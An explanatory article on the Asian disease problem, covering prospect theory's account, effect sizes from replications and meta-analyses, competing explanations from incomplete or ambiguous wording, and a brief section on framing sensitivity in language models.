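# The Asian disease problem and framing effects in choices over lives

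## The 1981 experiment and prospect theory's explanation

The Asian disease problem is the best-known demonstration of a framing effect, a change in people's choices caused by describing the same options differently. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman introduced it in the journal *Science*. Respondents choose between two programmes to fight an imagined epidemic that threatens 600 lives. Most choose the safe programme when the outcomes are described as lives saved, and the risky one when they are described as deaths. In a survey of the field, the philosopher Till Grüne-Yanoff treats the problem as the prototype of all framing experiments (Grüne-Yanoff (2016), *Framing*).

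### Two versions of one problem

*The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981) reports answers that students at Stanford University and the University of British Columbia gave to brief questionnaires in class. All of them read that the United States was preparing for an unusual disease that would probably kill 600 people, that two programmes were available, and that the stated consequences were exact scientific estimates. Each student then saw the options described either by the number of lives saved (the gain frame) or by the number of deaths (the loss frame).

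| | Sure option | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Gain frame (152 people) | 200 people will be saved: 72% chose this | 1/3 probability that 600 people will be saved, 2/3 probability that no people will be saved: 28% |
| Loss frame (155 people) | 400 people will die: 22% chose this | 1/3 probability that nobody will die, 2/3 probability that 600 people will die: 78% |

The two rows describe the same pair of programmes, provided that "200 people will be saved" means exactly 200. If 200 of 600 people live, 400 die, and a one-in-three chance that all 600 live is also a one-in-three chance that nobody dies. Yet support for the sure option was 50 percentage points lower in the second row. Tversky and Kahneman had seen the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

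Each respondent saw only one version of the problem, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the group percentages can be used to estimate how many people would have switched with the wording. Suppose the two groups were alike, so that out of any 100 such people, 72 would take the sure option in the gain frame and 78 would take the gamble in the loss frame. Those 150 choices are spread over 100 people, so at least 50 people would make both, switching with the wording. Sampling error in groups of this size moves that minimum by about ten points either way. The true share could be much higher, because the percentages are also compatible with 72 people switching in the usual direction and another 22 switching in the opposite one.

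Each participant saw only one version of the problem, so the results do not show how many people were unaffected by the wording. Someone who took the gamble in the gain frame might also have gambled in the loss frame, or might have switched to the sure option. Kühberger (2023), in *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects*, is therefore mistaken to treat the minority in each row as unaffected when he writes that about a quarter of participants showed no effect. To find out, a researcher has to give both versions to the same person. *When Irrational Biases Are Smart*, a review of the psychology of such choices, reports that the pattern is weaker but still present under those conditions.

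### Why the reversal breaks a rule and caution does not

The obvious way to compare the programmes is by expected value, the average of the possible outcomes weighted by probability. The sure option gives 200 survivors, and the gamble gives 1/3 × 600 + 2/3 × 0, which is also 200. Counted in deaths, the sure option gives 400, and the gamble gives 2/3 × 600, which is also 400. A person who cared only about the average would have no reason to prefer either programme. The questionnaire had no option for indifference, but if everyone had been indifferent and picked at random, each group would have split roughly evenly.

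A strong preference for the sure option can nonetheless be rational. Under expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, people can assign their own utility u to each outcome, as long as they choose the option with the highest probability-weighted utility. Here that means comparing u(200 live) with 1/3 × u(600 live) + 2/3 × u(0 live). Suppose each further life saved adds a little less utility than the one before, for example because a person's utility is the square root of the number who live. The sure option then scores 14.1 and the gamble 8.2, so that person chooses the sure option. Someone whose utility is the square of the number gets 40,000 from the sure option and 120,000 from the gamble, so they gamble. Economists call the first person risk averse and the second risk seeking, and both are rational under the theory.

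Neither person can switch preferences between the frames. "400 people will die" describes an outcome in which 200 live, so its utility is still u(200 live), and the gamble's utility is also unchanged. No utility function can therefore yield a strict preference for the sure option in one frame and for the gamble in the other.

The rule at stake, called description invariance or extensionality, is that preferences should not depend on which of several equivalent descriptions a person reads. It is more basic than expected utility theory, because one can reject the theory's way of combining utilities and probabilities and still think that preferences among programmes should depend on the programmes themselves. Tversky and Kahneman themselves distinguished the rule from expected utility theory, using another set of epidemic questions discussed below.

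### Reference points, curved values and weighted probabilities

Kahneman and Tversky published prospect theory in 1979 as an account of how people actually choose. It divides a choice into two phases, in which a person first forms a picture of the options and then evaluates that picture.

In prospect theory, people judge outcomes against a reference point, which is the outcome they treat as neutral. They count better outcomes as gains and worse ones as losses. In the disease problem, the word "saved" suggests a baseline in which all 600 people die, so 200 survivors are a gain of 200, while "will die" suggests a baseline in which nobody dies, so the same outcome is a loss of 400.

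In the evaluation phase, people assign a subjective value to each gain or loss, and each additional unit changes that value less than the one before. The difference between gaining $10 and gaining $20 feels larger than the difference between gaining $110 and gaining $120, and the same is true of losses. The value curve therefore flattens in both directions from the reference point. It is also steeper for losses than for gains, because losing a sum hurts more than winning it pleases. Psychologists call this loss aversion.

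In prospect theory, people also distort probabilities. They multiply the value of each outcome by a decision weight, which is higher than the stated probability when the probability is small and lower when it is moderate or large. A certain outcome has a weight of 1. For a gamble that gives outcome x with probability p and otherwise nothing, the total is w(p) × v(x), where w is the weight and v is the value.

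People's attitudes to gains and losses differ even when the wording stays the same. In the 1981 paper, 84% of 150 respondents preferred a sure $240 to a 25% chance of $1,000, while 87% preferred a 75% chance of losing $1,000 to a sure loss of $750. These choices involve different outcomes, so holding both preferences doesn't violate description invariance. The combination is still a poor one. Together, the two popular options give a 25% chance to win $240 and a 75% chance to lose $760, while the two unpopular ones give a 25% chance to win $250 and a 75% chance to lose $750, which is better in every case. When Tversky and Kahneman showed these combined options to 86 other people, all of them chose the better pair. The disease problem requires both this difference in attitudes and wording that makes the same outcome a gain from one reference point and a loss from another.

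The other epidemic questions show that the weights matter separately from the curve. Most respondents thought a sure loss of 75 lives was worse than an 80% chance of losing 100, but most also preferred a 10% chance of losing 75 lives to an 8% chance of losing 100. This reversal violates expected utility theory, under which cutting both probabilities to a tenth cannot change the ranking, but it does not violate description invariance. In a third version, respondents read that lives were at risk only if a particular virus carried the disease, which had a probability of 10%, and that the programmes would then bring a sure loss of 75 lives or an 80% chance of losing 100. The overall chances were again 10% and 8%, but people answered as though the 75 deaths were certain. The second and third versions describe the same choice, so the different answers violate description invariance as well.

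### The calculation

The 1981 paper gave the shapes of the curves without numbers. The numbers in common use come from Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, who had 25 graduate students choose between gambles and sure sums of money over three one-hour sessions. For the median student, the value of a gain of x was x^0.88, and the value of a loss of x was −2.25 × x^0.88. The weights followed the formula

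w(p) = p^c / (p^c + (1 − p)^c)^(1/c)

with c = 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. Carrying these figures over from dollars to human lives is an assumption. What they offer is a check on whether curves of realistic size can produce the reversal at all.

Prospect theory's weighting formula turns the 1/3 chance of saving everyone in the gain frame into a weight of about 0.336, and the 2/3 chance that everyone dies in the loss frame into a weight of about 0.564. The outcomes in which nobody is saved or nobody dies are at the reference point, so they add nothing to the gamble's value.

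| | Sure option | Gamble | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain frame (value of lives saved) | 200^0.88 ≈ 106 | 0.336 × 600^0.88 ≈ 0.336 × 278.5 ≈ 94 | Sure option |
| Loss frame (badness of deaths, before multiplying by 2.25) | 400^0.88 ≈ 195 | 0.564 × 278.5 ≈ 157 | Gamble |

The value curve and the probability weights contribute differently in the two frames. In the gain frame, the weight of 0.336 is almost exactly 1/3, so the preference for the sure option comes from the curve, on which 200 lives are worth well over a third as much as 600. In the loss frame, the curve alone would leave the options close, at 195 for the sure deaths and 186 for the gamble. About three quarters of the final gap comes from the weighting, which reduces the 2/3 chance that all 600 die to 0.564. Other parameters would change this balance. DeKay (2026) points out in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option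 descriptions are matched and complete* that prospect theory can produce the effect through the value curve, the weights, or both.

The multiplier of 2.25 cancels out. Including it makes the loss-frame values 439 and 353, with the gamble ahead by the same ratio. A multiplier of 1 or 10 would give the same choice, because every outcome in the loss frame is a loss or zero, so the multiplier scales both options equally. Loss aversion therefore plays no part in prospect theory's explanation of the disease problem. Popular accounts often say otherwise. For example, the reference entry *prospect theory* on the BehavioralEconomics site says that people take more risks to avoid losses because they dislike losses more than they like equivalent gains. The textbook chapter *The reflection effect* correctly attributes the result to diminishing sensitivity, the flattening of the curve in both directions.

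Loss aversion would matter if one option mixed gains with losses, and it would then favor the sure option. Someone who takes the 200 sure survivors as their baseline would see the gamble as a 1/3 chance of 400 more survivors and a 2/3 chance of 200 fewer. The possible gain comes to about 66 and the possible loss, after the loss-aversion multiplier, to about 134, so this person would choose the sure option under either wording.

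The typical student's curves also give the certain outcome that would be exactly as good as the gamble. In the gain frame, it is the number of lives saved whose value is 94, which is about 174. In the loss frame, it is the number of deaths whose badness is 157, which is about 313 and leaves 287 people alive. The same gamble is therefore equivalent to 174 survivors under the first description and 287 under the second. If a sure programme would leave 230 people alive, the curves predict that this student will accept it when it "saves 230" and turn it down when "370 will die".

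The calculation assumes that the wording sets the reference point. Prospect theory explains why someone who thinks in gains avoids risk and someone who thinks in losses takes risks, but it does not predict that a reader of the sentence "400 people will die" will think in losses. Tversky and Kahneman acknowledged in 1992 that there was no formal theory of framing, only some knowledge of the rules by which people represent a problem.

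### Two predictions

An explanation fitted to a known result also needs to predict other results correctly. Prospect theory's explanation makes predictions that researchers can test without measuring anyone's value curve.

The first prediction concerns the zero outcomes. The gain-frame gamble states that there is a 2/3 probability that no people will be saved. Prospect theory gives that outcome a value of zero, so it adds nothing to the gamble's value, whatever its weight. Removing the clause, so that only "a 1/3 probability that 600 people will be saved" remains, should therefore leave the gamble exactly as attractive as before. The same applies to the loss-frame clause about nobody dying. Experiments have mostly contradicted this prediction. DeKay reports that removing both clauses usually makes the framing effect disappear.

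The second concerns small probabilities. The 1992 paper revised the theory into cumulative prospect theory, which assigns weights to ranked outcomes and allows different weights for gains and losses. For a gamble with a single non-zero outcome, the arithmetic is the same as above. Since people overweight small probabilities, a small chance of a large gain should look better to them than its average, and a small chance of a large loss should look worse. The theory therefore predicts that people will gamble for gains and play safe over losses, the opposite of the classic pattern. With the 1992 parameters, the switch comes at a probability a little under 1/4, not far below the 1/3 in the original problem. The students' choices about money fitted this prediction very well. At probabilities of 10% or less, 78% of their choices over gains were risk seeking and 80% of those over losses were risk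 averse, and 22 of the 25 students showed the full pattern.

Testing this on disease problems takes some care, because a small chance of rescue is also a large chance of death. Suppose the gamble has a 1/10 chance of saving all 600 people and the sure option saves 60. In the gain frame, the calculation favours the gamble, 52 to 37. In the loss frame, the choice is between a 9/10 chance of 600 deaths and 540 sure deaths, and the gamble is again better, with a loss of 216 against 254. The theory therefore predicts that most people will gamble in both frames when the same problem is described both ways. The opposite pattern should appear only when one compares gain-frame problems that have a small chance of rescue with loss-frame problems that have a small chance of death.

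Kühberger and colleagues (1999), in *The effects of framing, reflection, probability, and payoff on risk preference*, began their meta-analysis of disease-type studies by separating probability, payoff and frame in this way. They found a trend in the direction the theory predicts, with people becoming more risk averse over gains and more risk seeking over losses as probabilities rose. But the pattern did not reverse at low probabilities, and Kühberger, looking back in 2023, cites a similar result from a more recent test of formal models. The frame explained more of the variation in choices than probabilities or payoffs did. Larger payoffs also made people more cautious, which the calculation above does not predict. With a value curve of the form x^0.88, multiplying every number in the problem by a thousand leaves the predicted preference unchanged.

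Later work on probability partly supports the theory. DeKay and Garge (2023), in *Probabilities and the Risky-Choice Framing Effect*, replicated an earlier finding that the effect is smaller at extreme probabilities, such as 1% and 99%, than at moderate ones. The 1992 parameters imply the same pattern for a single problem described in two ways, because the values they give the gamble in the two frames converge at the extremes. However, *High But Not Low Probability of Gain Elicits a Positive Feeling* reports a money task in which framing changed choices only when the chance of winning was high, and contrasts it with the disease problem, where the effect stays strong at low chances as well. It suggests that the difference comes from the wording of the gamble, not from decision weights. The gamble read the same in both frames of the money task, whereas in the disease problem the wording of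 both options changes.

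## How large the effect is and when it fails to appear

In the 1981 experiment, fewer people chose the sure option when outcomes were described as deaths rather than lives saved, and the majority choice changed from the sure option to the gamble. Later studies often find a drop in support for the sure option but no change in the majority choice. In Kühberger's invented example, 10 of 30 people take the sure option in the gain frame and 3 of 30 take it in the loss frame. The difference is statistically significant, but most people gamble in both frames.

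Any shift in choices between frames violates description invariance, even if the same option is more popular in both. Prospect theory predicts a full reversal, so a shift without one can be strong evidence against invariance but only weak evidence for prospect theory.

Researchers usually report the shift as Cohen's d, which expresses the difference between two groups in standard deviations. When choices split about evenly overall, a d of 0.2 means a gap of about 10 percentage points between the frames, a d of 0.5 means about 24, and a d of 1 means about 45.

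### Replications and pooled estimates

The cleanest estimate for the standard problem comes from the Many Labs project, in which dozens of research teams repeated 13 psychological findings with the same web questionnaire. *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (Klein, Ratliff and colleagues, 2014) reports answers to the disease problem from 6,271 people in 36 samples. The questionnaire dropped the word "Asian" and replaced the United States with each respondent's own country. The effect was d = 0.60, with a 99% confidence interval from 0.53 to 0.67. The share of people choosing the certain option differed by about 28 percentage points between the two framings, compared with 50 points in the original 1981 study, for which the team calculated d = 1.13.

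The effect was significant in 31 of the 36 samples and never significant in the opposite direction. Five nonsignificant results are unsurprising, since a sample of 100 people would fail to show an effect of this size about one time in five. Klein and colleagues found no more variation between samples than chance would produce, and no difference between American and foreign samples or between laboratory and online ones.

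Meta-analyses, which pool published studies, give a wider range of estimates. Kühberger's first, from 1998, combined more than 200 results from about 30,000 people and found an average d of 0.31. His 2018 meta-analysis with Steiger corrected for publication bias, the tendency of journals to print significant results and leave out the rest, and found a d of 0.52. Kühberger reads the upward correction as a sign that framing research has no publication bias. But he also says that researchers still dispute the correction methods, so Many Labs is the better safeguard because it included every sample, whatever the result.

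The 1998 average is also a poor guide to the disease problem because it includes gambling, business and social tasks with many different designs. In the 2018 analysis, the effect ranged from 0.16 to 0.91 depending on such features. The 1999 meta-analysis covered only problems modelled on the original. Across more than 40 studies, 63% of people chose the sure option in the gain frame and 41% in the loss frame. The majority preference still reversed, but the difference between frames was much smaller than in 1981. For comparison, a meta-analysis by McDonald (2021) of 109 articles on framing in moral judgments found an average effect of 0.50 when each person read only one version, with some evidence of publication bias.

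### The problem during a real epidemic

In the spring of 2020, a volunteer network of about 150 researchers included the disease problem in COVIDiSTRESS, an international survey about life in the pandemic. *Replicating the Disease framing problem during the 2020 COVID-19 pandemic* (Rachev, Han and colleagues, 2021) reports an effect of d = 0.69 among 88,181 respondents in 47 countries. Im and Chen (2022) reported a similar figure from the same survey, so theirs is not a second replication.

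Rachev and colleagues predicted that stress would enlarge the effect, and they take the difference between their d of 0.69 and the Many Labs figure of 0.60 as support. Part of that difference comes from how d was calculated. Rachev and colleagues used odds, whereas the Many Labs figure matches a calculation from correlations, and the odds method would have given about 0.65 for Many Labs. Within the survey, people who reported more stress or more concern about the virus showed a larger framing effect, but these differences were less than a tenth the size of the framing effect.

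| Evidence | People | Cohen's d | Approximate gap between frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original experiment, 1981 | 307 | 1.13 | 50 points |
| Meta-analysis of all risky-choice designs, 1998 | 30,000 | 0.31 | 15 points |
| Many Labs, 2014 | 6,271 | 0.60 | 28 points |
| Meta-analysis corrected for publication bias, 2018 | not stated | 0.52 | 25 points |
| COVIDiSTRESS, 2020 | 88,181 | 0.69 | 30 points |

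The size of the effect varied between countries in COVIDiSTRESS. Many Labs did not find such variation, but it was a weaker test because 25 of its 36 samples were American and most were small. The COVIDiSTRESS organisers recruited through social media, and nearly three quarters of the respondents were women and a fifth of all respondents came from Finland. The differences between countries may therefore partly reflect who chose to take part. People in richer countries chose the sure option more often, but national income had no clear relation to the size of the framing effect.

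### A replication that failed

The political scientist Brian Gaines put a COVID version of the problem to 1,000 Americans in September and October 2020, as part of a large online election survey. Support for the sure option was only about 5 points higher in the gain frame than in the loss frame, as Gaines (2025), in *Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic*, reports. The p-value was 0.23, so a gap of that size would often arise by chance even if wording had no influence. It also implies a margin of error of roughly eight points either way. The true gap could be zero or a dozen points, but a gap like the 28 points of Many Labs is very unlikely. (The paper understates the contrast with 1981 by describing the Many Labs interval as 53% to 67% of the original effect. Those figures are values of d. As shares of the original they come to 47% and 59%.)

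Sampling error is therefore a poor explanation, and the remaining candidates are the questions and the setting. Respondents imagined that they ran pandemic policy for their state. They were given an expert report in which ending all remaining restrictions would cause 600 deaths per week, and two other options would relax the rules more slowly. Option 1 would "save 200 of those 600 people" in the gain frame and result in 400 deaths in the loss frame. Option 2 was a gamble with the usual chances of 1/3 and 2/3. A third group read a version that mentioned both deaths and lives saved.

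This differs from the original in several ways, some of which Gaines discusses. The phrase "of those 600", which he added by accident, makes it easier to notice that the two options have the same expected value, and it hints at the 400 who are not saved. But the phrase appears only where the text mentions lives saved, and the results differed most from those of 1981 in the loss frame. Among respondents who also answered a question about COVID deaths in their circle, between 46% and 48% took the sure option in the loss frame, compared with 22% in 1981.

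The deaths also now result from a decision to reopen, whereas in the original they result from a disease that the programmes fight. People who compared both options with the restrictions already in force might have thought in terms of deaths under either wording. Prospect theory would then predict a preference for the gamble in both frames, but respondents split roughly evenly.

The weekly death toll may matter more. The original problem describes one outbreak and one gamble, but a reader of the new version could suppose that the 1/3 chance applies separately each week. Good and bad weeks would then average out, and the gamble would come close to the sure option. People would have little reason to prefer either, however the options were worded. This explanation is a guess, since no experiment has changed only the weekly toll.

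Gaines's data tentatively suggest that the wording had more influence on people more affected by the pandemic, though he had wondered whether living through one would make people take the question more seriously and so resist the wording. The 134 respondents who knew someone who had died of COVID showed a gap of about 20 points, and those who had lost sleep over the pandemic showed a gap of about 14, while the others in each comparison showed little or none. These groups were too small for the gaps to reach significance, but COVIDiSTRESS also found slightly larger effects among worried people.

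DeKay's 2026 replication of *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions* (DeKay and Dou, 2024) found framing effects in 1,697 people whose make-up closely matched the US census. Sampling a cross-section of Americans instead of students is therefore not enough to explain why the effect fails to appear.

The pandemic setting alone is an even less likely explanation. Gaines compares his result with 11 others from 2020, reported in six articles. None of the 11 matched the 1981 effect, but most were at least as large as the Many Labs estimate. Some of the researchers kept the original text and others rewrote it around COVID, with little sign that this made a difference. One team asked the question both early and late in the year and got indistinguishable results. Gaines's study is the outlier, most likely because of some feature of his scenario that the others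 lacked. Identifying that feature would take an experiment that changes the features one at a time.

### What changes the effect

Comparing separate studies is a slow way to learn which details matter, because the studies usually differ in many respects at once. In *Accelerating Psychological Science With Metastudies*, DeKay and colleagues (2022) used a faster method, the metastudy, which consists of a great many tiny experiments, each with a different combination of features drawn from a large set. They varied what was at stake (600 human lives, 3,600 animals, 24,000 acres of crops or a $15,000 investment) and multiplied those amounts by anything from 0.1 to 10. They used 13 probabilities, written as fractions, percentages or words. They also changed the order and layout of the options, gave some people options with unequal expected values, and sometimes replaced the sure option with a slightly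 risky one.

The gap averaged about 26 points, and according to Kühberger it held up well across almost all of these changes, except for extreme probabilities. The result for unequal expected values is especially useful because the options in the original problem have the same average outcome, so the wording might affect only people who have no preference. If the effect persists when one option is better on average, wording can also influence people who have a reason to choose that option.

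It is less clear whether the effect depends on the number of people at risk. In experiments from the 1990s, including those in *Framing Effects: Dynamics and Task Domains* (1996), the psychologist X. T. Wang found the usual effect when the disease threatened hundreds or thousands of strangers. With small groups it disappeared, and most people chose the gamble under either description. Wang proposed that people think of a small group as something like a family, whose members should all have the same chance to live. The metastudy included amounts as low as 60 lives, a size at which Wang had found no effect, so its generally stable results are hard to reconcile with his. The difference may be partly because Wang's participants judged a single scenario about a small community, while the metastudy averaged over many features. His result still suggests that a framing effect can vanish when people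 have a strong preference that neither description changes.

### Repeated answers, careful thinkers and experts

In *Deep Thoughts and Shallow Frames* (2003), Robyn LeBoeuf and Eldar Shafir examined why the effect weakens when the same person answers both versions. They measured how much participants enjoyed effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. People who scored high on this trait were as susceptible to the wording as everyone else when they saw only one version of a problem, but they gave more consistent answers than others when they saw both.

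The likely reason is that someone who reads only the version with 400 deaths has no other answer to be consistent with. Careful thought helps once people can see that two questions are the same, but it does not prompt most people to restate a single question in other terms. This fits the wider research on individual differences, where Kühberger finds no consistent relation between framing and thinking styles, and little influence from skill with numbers. Deliberation has reduced the effect in some experiments, and time pressure has increased it in others.

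Expertise has not done much to prevent the effect either, though the evidence is uneven. Tversky and Kahneman gave no figures for the physicians they mentioned in 1981. Kahneman later recalled that Tversky had found the same reversal among public-health officials, including people who made decisions about vaccines. In Gaines's retelling, the officials responded with "embarrassed silence" when they saw how inconsistent their answers were as a group. Both reports are anecdotes without a comparison group.

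In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman gave a version of the disease problem to professional philosophers and to academics in other fields. The philosophers were just as susceptible to framing as the other academics. Some participants had to wait before answering and were encouraged to consider other ways of describing the case, but this made no difference. Neither did familiarity with framing effects or self-reported expertise on the issue.

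The COVIDiSTRESS survey suggests that familiarity with the problem modestly reduces the framing effect. The effect was smaller by about 0.15 in units of d among the 6,946 respondents who recognised the problem than among those who did not. This is compatible with the finding from philosophers, because that study could easily have missed a difference that a survey this large can detect. Either way, most of the effect remains among people who have seen the problem before.

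### Language models

*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) put similar questions to AI language models. Models trained for step-by-step reasoning (GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) were insensitive to gain and loss frames, while conversational models (GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) were highly sensitive. However, the questions were about money, and the loss version turned winnings into losses. A model could treat a sure gain of $3,500 differently from a sure loss of $3,500 without violating description invariance, because the outcomes are different. The experiment measures how close the models come to maximising the average payoff in each case, not whether their choices change when the same outcome is described in two ways.

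Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, used matched descriptions. They asked GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3 235B and Llama 4 Maverick to answer directly, without a reasoning step. With no further information, the models picked the safe option 27 to 79 percentage points less often under loss wording. Those figures pool four scenarios (an outbreak, a reserve fund, a storm and a wildfire), so they are not estimates for the disease problem alone, and they do not carry over to newer models. They also depend on the exact wording: paraphrases that kept the frame and the numbers moved the gap by 7 to 50 points, depending on the model. In most models the gap shrank when the prompt let them read extra details about the options, but most of those details favoured the safe choice. Even with those details, GPT-4.1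 gambled in about a quarter of runs and GPT-4o in about a third when the outbreak was described in deaths, but both hardly ever gambled in the other scenarios. This may be because the outbreak scenario is the closest to the famous textbook problem, which may have been in the models' training data.

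## How much of the effect comes from incomplete or ambiguous wording

In the 1981 text of the disease problem, and in most replications, the gamble is described for all 600 people, with the chance that everyone lives and the chance that everyone dies. The sure option is described for only some of them. The gain frame mentions the 200 who live and omits the other 400, while the loss frame mentions the 400 who die and omits the other 200. Researchers call the omitted part the complement. Readers can work it out by subtraction, but the text doesn't prompt them to.

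The two frames differ in the verb ("saved" or "die") and in which people the sure option mentions. Under prospect theory, the effect comes from describing the outcomes as gains or losses, but some or all of it could come from leaving the other people unmentioned.

### Some saved, or none saved

Valerie Reyna and Charles Brainerd explain the effect with fuzzy-trace theory, which doesn't use value curves or decision weights. According to the theory, people take in both the exact numbers and the rough meaning, or gist, of what they read, and choose by the simplest gist that separates the options. The simplest gist of a quantity is whether there is some or none.

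In the gain frame, "200 people will be saved" becomes "some people will be saved", and the gamble becomes "some people will be saved or no one will be saved". Both options include "some saved", so the choice depends on the possibility that no one is saved. Only the gamble carries that possibility, so people take the sure option. In the loss frame, the sure option becomes "some people will die" and the gamble becomes "some people will die or no one will die". Only the gamble offers the possibility that no one dies, so people gamble. They turn to finer comparisons, such as more against fewer, and then to the numbers themselves, only if the simple gist doesn't separate the options.

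If the effect comes from a some-or-none comparison, it should not need numbers. Reyna and Brainerd (1991), in *Fuzzy-trace theory and framing effects in choice*, left the numbers out of standard framing problems and still found the effect. Reyna (2012), in *A new intuitionism*, reports that removing the numbers makes the effect larger. The effect therefore does not depend on exact calculation, such as multiplying 600 by 1/3. But people could still imagine rough quantities and value them as prospect theory describes, so the result is only indirect evidence for the some-or-none comparison.

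### Deleting half of the gamble

A sharper test removes one of the gamble's outcomes. Prospect theory predicts that deleting the zero outcome (nobody saved, or nobody dying) will change nothing. Fuzzy-trace theory attributes the preference entirely to that outcome, so it predicts that the effect will vanish, because the gain frame then compares "some saved" with "some saved". Deleting the non-zero outcome instead leaves "some saved" against "none saved", which should enlarge the effect under fuzzy-trace theory. Prospect theory also predicts a large effect in this case, because a gamble with only a zero outcome has no value, so only deleting the zero outcome can distinguish the two theories.

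Anton Kühberger and Carmen Tanner tested all three versions in 2010 with 558 people, mostly from Europe and the United States. The problems were about the environment, and one described a disease threatening 12 species of fish. In *Risky choice framing with various problem descriptions* (2021), Zhou, Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,119 people in China. DeKay's 2026 experiment included the same versions among many others. The table gives the share of choices that went to the gamble, first in the gain frame and then in the loss frame.

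| Description of the gamble | Original, 2010 | China, 2021 | United States, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both outcomes | 30% → 61% | 44% → 65% | 24% → 48% |
| Zero outcome deleted | 52% → 48% | 57% → 54% | 37% → 30% |
| Non-zero outcome deleted | 23% → 78% | 31% → 76% | 11% → 82% |

All three experiments contradict prospect theory's prediction. When the description of the gamble omits the zero outcome, the usual effect disappears, and the small differences that remain are in the opposite direction. Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern when they set the gamble's chance of success at 25%, 47% or 72%.

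They also varied the average outcome. In a problem about sick children, the sure option always protected the health of 10 children, while the gamble protected 8, 10 or 12 on average. The pattern again stayed the same, which they take as further support for fuzzy-trace theory. But one result fits the theory less well than they suggest. Without the zero outcome, the simple gist no longer separates the options, so people should rely on the numbers. Yet in the gain frame, 56% chose the gamble when it was worse on average and 60% when it was better. Participants seem to have given the numbers little weight even then.

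The explicated valence account of Tombu and Mandel (2015) is simpler and also predicts the results of the deletions. It holds that people prefer the option whose description sounds better. In the original gain frame, the description of the sure option contains only good news and that of the gamble contains good and bad, so people prefer the sure option. In the original loss frame, the description of the sure option contains only bad news, so people prefer the gamble, which is still mixed. Without the zero outcome, both options sound entirely good in the gain frame and entirely bad in the loss frame, so people have no reason to prefer either. The results of the deletions therefore count against prospect theory, but they don't show that people compare "some" with "none".

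### Completing the sure option

In experiments going back to Kühberger's in 1995, the asymmetry also typically disappeared when the sure option mentioned everyone, as in "200 people will be saved and 400 people will not be saved" in the gain frame and "400 people will die and 200 people will not die" in the loss frame. Fuzzy-trace theory and the valence account both predict this, because each option mixes good news with bad. Prospect theory does not clearly specify how people treat a phrase such as "400 people will not be saved". When Kühberger described the sure option only by what does not happen ("400 people will not be saved" or "200 people will not die"), the effect reversed.

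James Druckman (2001) used both verbs in a single description: "200 people will be saved and 400 people will die." Kühberger reports that the framing effect disappeared in this version, and adds that the cause could be either the presence of both verbs or the presence of both numbers. A description with both verbs belongs to neither frame, so testing whether the verbs have an influence of their own requires descriptions that give both numbers but are phrased entirely in terms of saving or entirely in terms of dying.

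### At least 200

The psychologist David Mandel suspects that many readers do not take the numbers as exact. In everyday language, a number often sets a minimum. For example, a bank that requires $200 to open an account will also accept $300. On this lower-bound reading, "200 people will be saved" means at least 200 will be, and perhaps some of the other 400 too, while "400 people will die" means at least 400 will.

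The sure options in the two frames describe different outcomes if their numbers are read as minimums. If at least 200 people are saved, there are between 200 and 600 survivors, whereas if at least 400 die, there are between 0 and 200. Someone who thought every number in each range equally likely would expect the sure option to leave 400 survivors in the gain frame and 100 in the loss frame. The gamble averages 200 survivors in both frames, provided the reader takes its description as exact. A person who only wanted to save as many people as possible would then choose the sure option in the gain frame and the gamble in the loss frame.

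In *Communicating numeric quantities in context*, Mandel (2015) reports that 58% of the people asked about the standard wording took the 200 to mean "at least 200", and 54% took the 400 to mean "at least 400". Yet the original text calls its figures "exact scientific estimates", which seems to rule this reading out.

In one of his 2014 experiments, Mandel tried to remove the ambiguity by adding "exactly" to the sure option. Under the original wording, 58% chose that option in the gain frame and 26% in the loss frame. When it read "exactly 200" or "exactly 400", the figures were 59% and 43%. The gap fell from 32 points to 16, but neither the remaining gap nor the reduction was statistically significant (p = 0.293 for the reduction). With about 38 people in each condition, the margin of error around the 16 points is roughly 22 points either way, so the results are consistent both with "exactly"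 removing the effect and with it making no difference.

Another experiment gave more direct support. Participants chose between programmes for 600 people in a war-torn region and then reported how they had interpreted the number in the sure option. Of the participants, 64% had read it as "at least", 30% as "exactly" and 6% as "at most". The framing effect appeared only among those who answered "at least". The few who answered "at most" showed a reversed effect, as Mandel and Kapler (2018) note in *Cognitive Style and Frame Susceptibility in Decision-Making*. The hypothesis predicts this reversal, since "at most 400 will die" is better news than "at most 200 will be saved".

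The study's design weakens this evidence. Participants explained how they had read the wording after they had chosen, so some may have picked the reading that made their choice look sensible. The "exactly" group was also less than a third of the sample, which makes a modest effect easy to miss.

Context changes how people read the numbers. When Mandel added the complement to the sure option, only 24% answered "at least" and 59% answered "exactly", and the frame no longer affected choices. In another version, readers learned that the programme had only 200 vaccines, and most took "200 saved" as a maximum (71%) and "400 die" as a minimum (64%). Under both readings, at most 200 people live, so the lower-bound hypothesis predicts no framing effect. Jou, Shanteau and Harris (1996) found none when they gave participants the vaccine explanation.

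### The dispute over "exactly"

In *Exactly*, a post on the blog Data Colada, Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson (2013) repeated Mandel's procedure with about 98 people in each condition. They found a strong framing effect (p < 0.001) even when the sure option contained the word "exactly". Their colleague Uri Simonsohn had used the word for years in a classroom demonstration. Among the 250 students in his two most recent classes, 63% chose the sure option when it was worded as saving exactly 200 people, and 25% chose it when it was worded as letting exactly 400 die. That 38-point gap is larger than the one Mandel found with the original wording.

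Mandel welcomed the replication and answered it at length in *Framing effects, replications, and scientific inference* (2013). He remained concerned about ambiguity, and in 2018 he and Kapler advised researchers to state that the numbers are exact, so that readers would be more likely to take the two frames to mean the same thing.

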